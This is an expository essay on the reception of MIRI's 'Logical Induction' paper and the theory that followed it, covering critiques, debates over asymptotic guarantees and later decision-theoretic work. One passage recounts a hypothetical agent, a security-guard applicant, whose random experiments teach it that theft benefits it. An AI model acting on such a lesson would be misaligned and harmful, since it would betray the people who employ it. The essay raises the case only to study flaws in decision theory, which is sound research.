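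John Baez, a mathematical physicist, said he had nothing to contribute "except a buzzphrase", bounded rationality. Economists use it for theories of decision-making that account for the time and effort reasoning takes. Baez expected the idea to matter for probabilities in mathematics and for AI that can do mathematics. His suggestion points to a gap in logical induction, since a logical inductor is not penalized for thinking longer and cannot decide that a question isn't worth the time.

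Soares answered that he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He said one open question was how to choose which computations to run. The thread ended after he asked Baez which directions he would like to see people explore.

### Aaronson's recommendation

The most prominent praise came in October from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog is widely read in theoretical computer science. Aaronson (2016) gave the paper one paragraph in a news round-up, *Stuff That's Happened*. He described its method as a market in "mathematical truth futures", called the paper "sophisticated" and hoped it would get "the attention it deserves" from mathematicians, logicians, economists and others.

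Aaronson added that he could not come close to doing the work justice in a paragraph, so he was recommending the paper, not reviewing it. His recommendation still carries some weight, because he did not praise everything he mentioned. In the same post he wrote that a paper by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark on deep learning seemed to contain many standard insights in different language. He also doubted one of its claims, because a theorem of the kind he had in mind would require a major breakthrough in complexity theory, and he raised no such doubt about logical induction.

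He invited readers to discuss the paper, but only five of the 81 entries below the post do. Another five are automatic notices of links from MIRI's blog and from sites that copied it, and much of the rest is about the American presidential election.

### Is logical omniscience a real problem?

The physicist Matt Leifer wrote the longest of the five comments, arguing under Aaronson's post that the paper set out to solve a "pseudo problem". The usual argument for logical omniscience is that a rational person never accepts a bet that is guaranteed to lose. Betting against a theorem is guaranteed to lose, so a rational person must give every theorem probability 1. Leifer thought the rule should apply only to bets that the person *believes* are guaranteed to lose. In 2016 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, so a mathematician could rationally bet on either side.

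Leifer accepted that his rule damages standard probability theory, in which the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities if A and B cannot both be true. In his view, this holds only for someone who believes that A and B exclude each other. He didn't mind, because such beliefs can be wrong. For example, a person might assume that a car cannot be both red and green, and then see a red car with green racing stripes. He thought the laws of logic were basically empirical, and that probabilities belong to statements in ordinary language rather than to sentences in a formal system.

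Leifer's rule removes the paradox without any traders or markets, because it allows a person to be unsure of a theorem without being irrational. But it puts almost no other limits on the probabilities a person can hold. Suppose someone gives each unseen digit of π a 30% chance of being a 7 and splits the remaining 70% among the other nine digits. They could see a million digits, about a tenth of them 7s, and keep the same probabilities. By Leifer's rule they have done nothing wrong, because no single bet they accept looks like a certain loss to them.

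Leifer would probably accept this consequence. He wrote that there is no situation in which all rational people must regard inductive reasoning as valid. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore about what a theory of rational belief is for. If the theory only has to keep a person consistent by their own standards, his rule may be enough. But someone designing a program that reasons about mathematics has to decide what probability the program will give the next digit, and his rule doesn't help with that.

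Benson-Tilsen made a similar point in his reply, noting that in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking had proposed a rule much like Leifer's, and that Ellery Eells had found it extremely weak. The rule penalises people only for beliefs that conflict with what they already know, so it gives them no incentive to discover anything new. The logical induction criterion provides that incentive, because a reasoner that never notices a simple pattern will lose an unlimited amount of money.

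This is a good answer, although a milder form of Eells's complaint also applies to logical induction. The criterion allows a reasoner to price 7s at 30 cents for a million digits, as long as it doesn't do so forever.

Benson-Tilsen's other main argument was that mathematics provides a standard for judging a reasoner. Two people who start with different opinions about an empirical question may disagree without either having made a mistake, but in mathematics their beliefs can be checked against what the axioms prove or refute. This standard does not cover undecidable statements, and Leifer had already pointed out that mathematicians may argue about how to extend the axioms to settle them.

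Benson-Tilsen conceded more than he needed to. He somewhat agreed that the laws of logic are empirical and said he was still confused about this. He also wrote that the criterion "does not seem particularly Bayesian" and that he hoped for an eventual complete solution within Bayesian probability theory.

Another commenter, Corey, replied that MIRI needed probabilities for formal statements because it wanted provable AI safety. Corey also cited Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from a few conditions on any numerical measure of plausibility. This argument was less effective because one of those conditions is that logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, which assumes the omniscience that Leifer rejected.

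Leifer saw some value in the paper. He compared its result to de Finetti's theorem about people who regard a series of events as exchangeable, meaning they think the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the probabilities. De Finetti showed that such people will learn from observed frequencies. Leifer thought Garrabrant and colleagues had likewise found conditions under which someone should reason inductively about mathematics.

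The comparison is apt but understates the result. In de Finetti's theorem, a person must decide beforehand which events to treat as exchangeable, whereas a logical inductor learns the frequency in every efficiently generated pseudorandom sequence without those sequences being identified in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a program can meet their condition. Leifer did not return to the thread, so we don't know whether any of the replies persuaded him.

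### How independent were these readers?

Gregory, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismissed the bloggers as members of MIRI's circle. He was largely right about Yuan, who had been an intern at MIRI.

Aaronson's case is less clear. As far as Soares knew, he had never worked with MIRI, but he had been in contact with it for years. He had recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which MIRI volunteers transcribed (*New Transcript*, 2013), and had given MIRI an interview, published as *Scott Aaronson on Philosophical Progress*. *Logical Induction* thanks him for "valuable comments and discussions", so he had discussed the paper with the people who wrote it before he recommended it.

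He was not a follower of MIRI, however. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he recalled that he had long seen the institute's work as "almost a form of theology". He meant, without derision, that it reasoned from first principles about a being of unlimited intelligence. He therefore had no obvious reason to flatter MIRI, and the logical induction paper contained actual theorems he could admire.

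Baez had also encountered MIRI's work before, having written a blog post about its December 2013 workshop on logic and probability, according to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Nothing in the comments by Corfield, Mike Shulman, Tao or Leifer suggests a connection with MIRI.

People closer to MIRI were more enthusiastic. Yuan was the closest to the institute and the most excited, and Aaronson knew its staff and praised the paper. Corfield and Leifer, who wrote as outsiders, doubted that it addressed the right problem. These are only a few people, and while friends may be generous, they also tend to have read more of the work. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty interpreting Paul Christiano's optimism, which makes the favourable review it later obtained from a machine learning researcher more valuable than either blog post.

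### Who checked the proofs?

None of these responses is an independent check of the mathematics. Aaronson said he was not trying to do the paper justice, and Mike Shulman said he had not read how the algorithm worked. A commenter on Aaronson's blog using the name gentzen praised the paper's scholarship, including its treatment of Gödel's theorem. Gentzen thought a well-known textbook by E. T. Jaynes had got the theorem badly wrong, but admitted not being qualified to judge the paper.

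Oscar Cunningham came closest to checking the argument, in the comments under Yuan's post. When the computer scientist Jamie Vicary complained that Yuan had stopped "just before the fun bit", Cunningham supplied an outline of the algorithm that is correct apart from some details. Cunningham had clearly understood the main idea, but the outline doesn't amount to a verification of the argument.

There is still little reason to doubt the central theorem. Its proof is fairly short and uses standard tools, so a serious error would be hard to miss. The proofs of the many other theorems fill long appendices, so confidence in those results depends more on how careful the writers were.

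### Conference, journals and seminars

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, 2017) is the conference version of the paper and its formal publication. Garrabrant wrote it with the same four co-authors, and it appeared in the proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). MIRI reported in August 2017 that it had presented the work at the sixteenth TARK meeting. TARK suited the work because it brings together logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists who study what agents know and how they reason.

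Acceptance at the conference shows that specialists with no obligation to MIRI thought the work worth presenting. It is weaker evidence that the proofs are correct, because the 15-page conference version left out most of the detail in the full paper, which has about 130 pages.

Rob Bensinger said in autumn 2016 that MIRI was submitting "Logical Induction" to journals and would announce any change in its status. He thought the result was useful research that could also start collaborations with academics, a combination he did not expect of all MIRI's work. But in January 2025, Scott Garrabrant's page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, listed no journal version. It listed the full paper only as a preprint and as a report in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online series where Garrabrant and colleagues had posted it nine days after MIRI's announcement. The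 separate dblp record for the paper still showed only a preprint in December 2025.

It is unclear whether journals rejected the paper or MIRI stopped trying. Garrabrant could publish in demanding venues, since he and Igor Pak had a paper on counting permutation patterns that same year at SODA, a leading algorithms conference. Computer scientists often treat a conference paper as the final version, and Bensinger had said that MIRI saw no point in recreating academia's pressure to publish. The lack of a journal article is therefore weak evidence against the mathematics, but it means that a donor could not point to referees who had approved the full set of proofs.

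Academics also heard about the work in person. Critch presented it at the University of Pennsylvania in November 2016 (*Logic and Computation Seminar*), under the name "Garrabrant induction". A session at Cambridge covered the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, introducing it with the question of how far to believe famous unsettled conjectures. Interest at TARK continued after 2017, and Oesterheld and two co-authors presented related work there in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023).

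### Philosophers on logical omniscience

Philosophers were working on logical omniscience long before MIRI, and many of them have different goals from MIRI's. They want to describe what a person with limited reasoning ability can infer from what they know, or how such a person should act before they have solved a problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026, gives the example of a chess player who overlooks a threat until a friend explains that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square and then force checkmate. The player already knew the rules, the position, and that the bishop could move there, but hadn't put this information together in a form they could act on. Schwarz argues that explaining such failures requires a model of how an agent's memory works and how that shapes the agent's decisions. He calls this the heart of the problem and complains that discussions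 often ignore it.

Logical induction does not provide such a model, since its algorithm tries every efficient betting strategy in turn. The chess player's difficulty is applying the right knowledge before the next move. Corfield noticed much the same gap in the paper ten years earlier, when he asked how a mathematician recognizes which facts matter to a conjecture.

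## What did alignment researchers say for and against it?

The fullest public argument among alignment researchers about logical induction took place in 2017, on a forum for technical work on AI alignment. Tarn Fletcher posted a link there, titled *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, to a Tumblr essay by a writer who gave his name as Rob and later joined the discussion. Rob accepted the theorems but objected that the logical induction criterion is too weak to pick out methods that work well in any finite time.

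His main opponent was Vadim Kosoy, whose own paper had applied a similar betting idea to forecasting. Sam Eisenstat, who used logical induction in his own research, also defended the paper. A commenter whom Kosoy addressed as Alex sided with Rob.

### One trader at a time

Rob pointed out that the criterion rules out unlimited profit but sets no deadline for the reasoner to correct any particular fault in its prices.

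Suppose there are infinitely many patterns to learn, and a reasoner learns the kth pattern on day 2^k. It eventually learns every pattern, so it passes any test of a single pattern. But by day 1,000 it has learned only nine, and on every day it has infinitely many left to learn. Mathematicians call this pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a single day by which the reasoner had learned all the patterns to within a given margin. For logical induction, this means, for instance, that each efficiently generated list of theorems has its own day after which the prices are good, but there may be no day that works for all the lists. Fletcher thought this point was the most interesting part of the essay.

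Rob illustrated the gap by imagining that someone secretly changed the algorithm to stop adding traders after the first 3↑↑↑3, a number far too large to write out. The change would destroy every guarantee in the paper, since a later trader might now make unlimited money. Yet nobody would see any difference in the output during their lifetime. Rob concluded that the guarantees have nothing to do with whether the method is useful.

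He also compared two ways of finding a root of an equation such as x² = 2. Newton's method starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. Starting from 1, it gets within about two millionths of the answer in three steps. The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tries them one by one. It also eventually gets as close as anyone likes, but Rob said that such a method is "just trolling you". It meets the technical definition of success without doing what people wanted the definition to capture. He thought the same criticism applied to the constructions in the paper that list all traders.

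### Can anyone know how long to wait?

Alex went further, comparing logical induction to a slow algorithm. An algorithm that takes about n^12 steps is too slow to use, but its discovery is still encouraging because someone may well improve it. If a problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution, however, an exponential-time algorithm is not a sign that an efficient one is near. Alex thought logical induction was roughly like the second case, except that the obstacle was computability, not just speed.

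Garrabrant and colleagues had pointed out that theorems have no computable deadline, but Alex's version covers every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of its limit. Another program could then compute each sentence's price on that day and put the sentence on a "yes" list if the price was above 50 cents and on a "no" list otherwise. Every provable sentence would go on the "yes" list, and every sentence the axioms refute on the "no" list.

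No program can sort sentences this way. Logicians can write a sentence ρ that amounts to "the sorting program puts ρ on the 'no' list". If the program puts ρ on the "yes" list, then ρ is false, and a record of the program's run proves it false, so ρ belonged on the "no" list. If the program puts ρ on the "no" list, the same kind of record proves ρ true, so ρ belonged on the "yes" list. The sorting program therefore cannot exist, and neither can the program that calculates waiting times.

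Alex concluded that there is no way "even in principle" to run logical induction until its probabilities are trustworthy, at least in the naive sense of being near their limiting values. An efficient approximation might complete each day's work in a reasonable time, but it would never complete enough days. Alex compared it to a randomised algorithm that is right very slightly more than half the time. A majority vote over enough runs would give the correct answer, but nobody could do enough of them.

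The argument is correct, but it applies to every computable method whose probabilities converge to coherent ones, so it is no reason to prefer a rival method of that kind. Distance from the limit is also a poor measure of how good an early probability is, since 10% is a sensible probability for a claim about a distant digit of π even if the claim is true. Alex anticipated this, and wrote that the paper does have theorems about early probabilities, but that each also describes what happens eventually, so they are not strong evidence that the good behaviour could appear in a reasonable time. This seems to me the more damaging half of the objection, because it concerns the properties that made logical induction better than its predecessors.

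### Is an asymptotic result worth having?

Kosoy at first dismissed the essay, saying it merely complained that the results are only asymptotic, which is true of "half of theoretical computer science". Kosoy saw the algorithm as proof that a method with certain desirable properties can exist.

Kosoy's example came from machine learning theory. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on past examples will converge on the best rule available, provided the set of rules is not too flexible. Neural networks of a given size meet this condition, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the one with the fewest errors. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little, and Kosoy wrote that nobody knew why it works. Kosoy expected logical induction likewise to have efficient counterparts for some large and natural class of problems, and thought it was probably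 good that nobody had found them yet.

The example partly supports Rob. The usual form of that theorem includes a formula for how many examples are enough for every rule in the set at once, but the logical induction criterion provides nothing comparable.

Kosoy gave a better answer on uniform convergence, arguing that no learner could have it here. If two theories make the same predictions until some very late date, nobody can tell them apart before then, and people also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones. Kosoy added that one paper cannot do everything. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a well-known theorem about how people with different starting beliefs come to make the same predictions, and they too gave no rate of convergence.

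Rob replied that he objected to the standard itself, whether or not anyone could meet it in practice. Kosoy agreed that the criterion is, in a relevant sense, too weak by itself, but argued that proving even this weak property was difficult and was a necessary step towards stronger ones. With the fractions, by contrast, it is trivial to prove that the method eventually works. Kosoy also expected the algorithm to have better properties than the criterion requires. Kosoy at first said that nobody had yet proved any, and thought that nobody had even stated them, but then remembered one.

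### A limit on each trader's winnings

Kosoy and Eisenstat each pointed to a limit on how much a given trader can win. Eisenstat first explained why it is too much to expect a single day after which no trader can increase its money by more than, say, 1%. A trader's program can contain facts that are very hard to compute, such as three consecutive digits of π from far beyond anything the reasoner has calculated. The reasoner has no quick way to choose between the 1,000 possibilities, so a bet on each should cost about a tenth of a cent per dollar of payout. A trader whose program includes the right digits can turn $1 into about $1,000, even though the reasoner has made no mistake. The same thing can happen on later days with other digits.

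Eisenstat also argued that doing well against even a finite number of traders is "already 'pretty good'", because a single trader can search for proofs in many different ways while checking a growing set of sentences for incoherent prices and statistical patterns.

What one can ask for is a ceiling on each trader's profit. The algorithm has such a ceiling, because the combined trader never gains more than $1 and its copies never lose more than $2 of its money between them. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b). So even if all the other copies do as badly as possible, the weighted profit of this one is at most $3, and its actual profit is at most

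3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The tenth trader on the list, with $1 to risk, can make at most $6,144. If it makes at least 10 cents each time it exploits a certain kind of error by the reasoner, it can do so at most 61,440 times. Learning theorists call this a mistake bound. It limits the number of errors but not the length of time over which they occur.

This is the best reply in the exchange, because the ceiling holds on every day, including the early ones. But for the hundredth trader with $1 to risk, the ceiling is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars, which is too high to offer practical protection. The ceiling also comes from the algorithm rather than the criterion, which a logical inductor would still meet if someone replaced its first trillion days of prices with nonsense. Eisenstat acknowledged that the paper does not state the ceiling, but said it takes little extra work to derive it from the proofs.

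### The order of the traders

The ceiling doubles with each place on the list, so the order of the traders matters a great deal. Rob's essay had compared the algorithm to a machine that writes out all possible strings of characters in an arbitrary order. Such a machine will eventually produce any given book, but that doesn't help someone who wants to read it. Kosoy answered that the order need not be arbitrary, and that traders with short programs can be put first, as Solomonoff induction does with its hypotheses, because simple patterns tend to matter more.

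They tested this against a standard method for fitting a curve to data when nobody knows how complicated the curve should be. The method tries simple families of curves before complicated ones and stops when extra flexibility is no longer worth the added complexity. Rob said any order would do equally well in the limit, but that starting with the simple families is crucial in practice. Kosoy replied that the order is always a judgement brought in from outside, and that this one works because most curves in the real world are fairly smooth.

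By this point Rob and Kosoy agreed on more than either seemed to expect. Rob said he would be interested in results about a version with well-ordered traders, and Kosoy admitted to having "no idea" whether the choice of programming language would affect that version much. In Solomonoff's theory, that choice has only a weak effect. Rob still maintained that if such a version worked, it would be for reasons beyond the criterion. He thought the criterion might serve as a sanity check but could mislead, because a fast and accurate method might have to commit some of the failures that the criterion forbids.

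Eisenstat conceded Rob's point that it was confusing to connect the traders with ensemble methods, the techniques for combining many models that Soares had mentioned when he announced the paper. He also thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor. One reason was the search for fixed points, the prices at which the combined trader cannot gain. With ten sentences and only 100 possible prices for each, there are 10^20 lists of prices to try, and the algorithm has to repeat the search every day.

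Another researcher who had studied logical induction was more hopeful. In a separate discussion, they told a sceptic that practical systems would come "close enough" to meeting the criterion for many of its lessons to carry over, but granted that online learning, an existing field, could provide much of this intuition.

### Ideal prices that fail the test

A poster called Diffractor later proved that prices that never change cannot meet the criterion, however sensible they are, and suggested that the criterion is too strong.

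In an endless series of coin tosses that the deductive process never reports, the first ten tosses have 1,024 possible results. If the prices of these results are coherent, they add up to $1, so at least one result costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, and $1 buys at least 1,024 shares in it. Diffractor's trader goes through all the possible results for longer and longer series of tosses. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next result. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it can never be down by more than $1. But when it reaches the cheapest result for ten tosses, its shares would be worth over $1,000 if that result were true. For twenty tosses they would be worth over $1 million, and the possible value has no upper limit as the series get longer.

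The trader never collects any of this, since nobody announces the tosses. It still counts as exploiting the market, because the definition values shares by what they would be worth in any plausible world. A logical inductor avoids this exploitation only because its prices keep changing, so a trader cannot rely on selling its shares for what it paid.

A logical inductor's prices approach a limit, P∞, which represents the reasoner's final and best opinions. Oddly, a reasoner who used P∞ unchanged from the first day would fail the logical induction criterion, while one who used any prices at all for the first trillion days could still satisfy it.

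Diffractor proposed two ways to relax the definition of exploitation: ignore profits that occur only in a negligible set of worlds, or require that a trader's net worth climb towards infinity and stay high. Diffractor's own trader is down $1 most of the time, with occasional spikes. Eisenstat sketched an argument that fixed prices would still be exploitable under the second definition. A trader can spend 50 cents on a result for the first toss, 25 cents on a result for the first two, and so on, each time extending the previous sequence with whichever outcome is cheaper. It never spends more than $1 in total and buys at least one share each time. In the world where the tosses follow that sequence, every share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth grows forever.

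The question came up again in the comments on a guide to logical induction by Mark Xu, an alignment researcher. One reader found Diffractor's result "pretty troubling". Abram Demski, who worked on these problems at MIRI, called it puzzling but "far from damning". He said that he and Eisenstat, who had done most of the work on the proof, had found a weaker criterion that fixed prices can meet. But a method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one for every process.

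Demski concluded that Garrabrant and colleagues had made a mistake by defining the criterion for one deductive process at a time, since the method is "really only interesting because it's universal". Fixed prices can do well against one process if whoever sets them already knows what it will publish, which Demski called "simple foreknowledge" rather than induction. Requiring success with every process excludes these prices, because they will do badly if a different process announces different facts. The paper's algorithm meets this requirement because it works for whichever deductive process one supplies.

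This is a convincing answer if the theorem is right, but Demski was recalling it from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. When a reader later asked, he said he had not written it up.

Requiring success with every process also affects how one should define a trader. In the original definition, a trader's strategy depends on the prices but does not take the published sentences as input. A technical note, *In the definition of a logical inductor, the deductive process is*, proposes giving each trader the sentences the process published by the day before. The trader may then use time polynomial in the number of days plus the total length of those sentences. With this change, the same trader can respond to whatever a process announces.

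### What they thought the paper was worth

Kosoy wrote in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* that the work "seems a decent result by any realistic standard". Another commenter hoped logical induction would turn out like Solomonoff induction, which has several definitions that are surprisingly equivalent. A third thought the lack of uniform convergence strongly suggested that nothing useful would come of the work.

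In a separate discussion, one researcher thought logical induction's main advantage over Solomonoff induction was that it could learn patterns of any kind. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's method can learn the regular parts of a sequence even when the rest is irregular. But as far as this researcher knew, nobody had proved that Solomonoff's method would give the same probability in advance to two future entries that are unpredictable but certain to be equal. A logical inductor must eventually do so if an efficient program can find such pairs, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the cheaper claim and selling the more expensive one.

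The betting idea had a precedent in defensive forecasting, a method in which a forecaster chooses probabilities so that a continuous betting strategy cannot profit from them. A commenter under Xu's guide thought the guide should have mentioned it. The originality of logical induction probably lies more in applying the betting idea to mathematical statements, and in what Garrabrant and colleagues derived from it.

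Demski and Kosoy returned to the subject in a later exchange about whether a theory of intelligence needs logic at all. Demski said logical induction had been "a big improvement" to his understanding of how mathematicians make conjectures. He had previously thought of a reasoner as choosing between complete models of the world, and he learned from logical induction how to work with partial ones, which describe some regularities and leave the rest open. He granted that the algorithm is infeasible and so cannot explain how people estimate the probability of a conjecture, but he said researchers now had some idea of what it means to do this well.

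Kosoy doubted that formal logic has much to do with acting successfully, and preferred to study agents that learn from experience. Kosoy did say that logical induction had encouraged a move away from strict Bayesian reasoning and towards incomplete models, but did not think logic was "the important part there."

These accounts are better evidence of deconfusion than a general report of feeling less confused, because Demski and Kosoy each named a specific idea that the paper had changed, and Kosoy did so while disputing MIRI's emphasis on logic. But both had ties to MIRI. Demski worked there, and MIRI had submitted Kosoy's earlier research to Open Philanthropy as an example of its best results.

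## What further theory came of it?

Researchers at or close to MIRI soon adapted the betting market to forecasts of random events and then to games. In 2023, Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published the most substantial successor, a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should choose between actions. By then MIRI had prioritized other work, and in 2024 it parted with the team that studied these questions.

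### Forecasting with incomplete models

Most forecasting methods have one of two guarantees. If the process that generates the observations is among the forecaster's hypotheses, the forecasts converge to the truth, even about the distant future, but this usually requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster. If the process could be anything, the forecaster can still do about as well as its best hypothesis, though generally only on short-term predictions.

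In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) looked for a position between the two. An incomplete model describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, in one such model of a stream of 0s and 1s, every second bit copies the one before it, and the other bits may follow any pattern or none. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The model is correct if the set contains the true distribution.

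Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster converges with probability 1 to every correct model on the list. In the example, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the next pair of bits will match, and that the pair a hundred places later will too, even if it never learns to predict the first bit of a pair. Each model has its own gamblers, whose bets make money if the model is correct and the forecasts depart from it. As in logical induction, the forecaster picks predictions at which the gamblers together make no net profit.

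This applies the method to random observations instead of theorems. But Kosoy deliberately ignored limits on computing time, which were the original reason for studying logical uncertainty. Kosoy and Alex Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, another framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the real world. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) named it one of the two most interesting pieces of public work that year.

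### Changing one's mind without Bayes's rule

Demski drew a more philosophical lesson, that a logical inductor need not update as a Bayesian would. Suppose φ costs 30 cents today, ψ costs 50 cents, and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents. If the deductive process outputs ψ tomorrow, a Bayesian must raise the probability of φ to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. A logical inductor might go to 35% or 60% instead, because its traders have had another day to compute and may have found something that no earlier hypothesis included.

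The usual defence of Bayes's rule is that anyone who updates differently will sometimes act against their own later interests. Logical induction is a partial answer to this argument, because its prices can move in ways that violate Bayes's rule, yet today's price still approaches the expected value of tomorrow's, and no efficient trader can make unlimited money from the changes.

Demski developed such ideas in his essay series "Implications of Logical Induction", which includes *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018), and in "Radical Probabilism" (2020). He told MIRI that one could see the 2020 essay as merely explaining the older result, but that he thought it "points at an important shift in perspective". By that description, the essay reinterprets the 2016 theorems without adding to them.

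### Games between logical inductors

In slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch pointed out that game theory and much of economics assume logically omniscient agents. He listed several concepts as underdeveloped for agents with limited computing power, including the correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a signal and nobody can gain by ignoring theirs. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees green does best to go if the other driver sees red.

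MIRI's *June 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a result called *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. If two logical inductors of similar strength play the same game repeatedly, their play converges to a correlated equilibrium. The proof adapts one from 1997 about players who learn from their opponents' past moves. If a player's forecasts are calibrated, the opponent goes left in about 70% of the rounds in which the player forecast a 70% chance of left. The best reply to the forecast is then also the best reply to what the opponent did across those rounds. The same is true of every other forecast. So the player could not have done better by switching to a different move in all the rounds in which they made a particular one, which is what defines a correlated equilibrium.

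The "kinda" in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* reflects real limits on the result. An inductor strong enough to simulate its opponent can beat it at matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The result also assumes "no subjective dependencies", apparently meaning that a player does not treat its own move as evidence about its opponent's. A reader asked in the comments whether there was a proof that this assumption holds in any non-trivial case, such as when the players are identical. One would most expect it to fail in that case.

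*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* proves that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, again because one can be stronger than the other. Suppose one inductor can do no better than 50% on a list of hard sentences, while a stronger one has worked out which are true. Their average price is about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one, so a trader can profit on every sentence by buying at 75 and selling at 25.

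### Why good probabilities are not enough

Demski and Garrabrant discuss logical induction only briefly in their survey of what is still confusing about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It appears in one subsection of one of the four problem areas, where they call it "an early attempt" at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction for mathematical uncertainty. They do not mention it when discussing how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor, although MIRI had earlier reported that logical induction helped most with that problem.

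The survey also explains why a theory of belief does not by itself determine what an agent should do. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true, because the agent does not take the $10 and, in logic, an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

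Replacing proofs with probabilities does not reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can still be misled if it occasionally tries each action at random to learn its consequences. Their example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a one-in-a-thousand chance of random theft, so the applicant learns from its experiments that it benefits from stealing, even though nobody would hire it if it stole as a matter of policy.

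### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and his co-authors avoid the question of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite list of options. It picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, while the rewards of the other options are undefined. With each choice, the agent also estimates the reward it will get.

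The agent competes with hypotheses, which correspond to the traders in logical induction. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" must meet two conditions.

1. It must not overestimate. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ the reward it gets, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must have no positive limit, or any positive level to which it keeps returning, as T grows.
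2. It must cover every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent needs a reason to ignore it. It has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation in a set of test rounds, and the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must sink towards minus infinity in the rounds where the agent rejects it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and an agent that always estimates 1 never receives a promise higher than its estimate. To meet both, an agent must make high estimates and then get rewards at least as large as it estimated.

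Suppose the agent must choose in each round between a sure payment of x and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. The hypothesis "take x, and you will get x" is always right, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least x from some round on. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the hypothesis "take the digit, and you will get 0.49" is slightly too low on average, and so are the versions with 0.499 and 0.4999. The estimate therefore also approaches at least 1/2, and the agent has to earn its estimate on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

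The same reasoning solves the problem of the $5 and $10 bills. Let $10 count as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. An agent that always took the $5 would need grounds for rejecting the hypothesis "take the $10, and you will get 1". It would have to test this hypothesis infinitely often, and the prediction would be correct every time. So the agent ends up taking the $10 nearly always, without random experiments or a theory of what would have happened otherwise.

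### How hypotheses bid for decisions

Oesterheld and his co-authors show that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

If one hypothesis has $2 and promises a reward of 0.6, while another has 30 cents and promises 0.9, the first wins with a bid of 0.6 because the second can bid only 30 cents. If the reward turns out to be 0.5, the winner loses 10 cents. Hypotheses that keep promising too much run out of money, and those that promise too little get richer.

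Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, so that a poor one eventually gets another chance. In one example, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, while the average amount given out per round must fall to zero. The first requirement ensures coverage, because a hypothesis that keeps losing auctions for lack of money must have lost an unlimited allowance in failed tests. The second prevents overestimation on average in the long run. No account falls below zero, so the winners' total losses, which equal the agent's total overestimation, cannot exceed the total allowance.

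This last argument gives a numerical limit on average overestimation for every round, which the theorems about logical inductors do not. In the example above, the total allowance over the first 1,000 rounds is about 12.3, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 on average. But the tenth hypothesis would have to wait about 10^43 rounds before its allowance alone let it bid 1. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets both requirements and cuts that wait to about 2,600 rounds, but it raises the limit on average overestimation at round 1,000 to about 0.1. The objection that logical induction gives no deadlines therefore applies only to the half of this construction that concerns testing good hypotheses in time.

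The auction also takes far less computation. A logical inductor has to search for prices that defeat all its traders at once, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid. The agent takes a little longer to run than the hypotheses it covers, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. It cannot be as fast as all of them, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different action and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

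### What such agents learn

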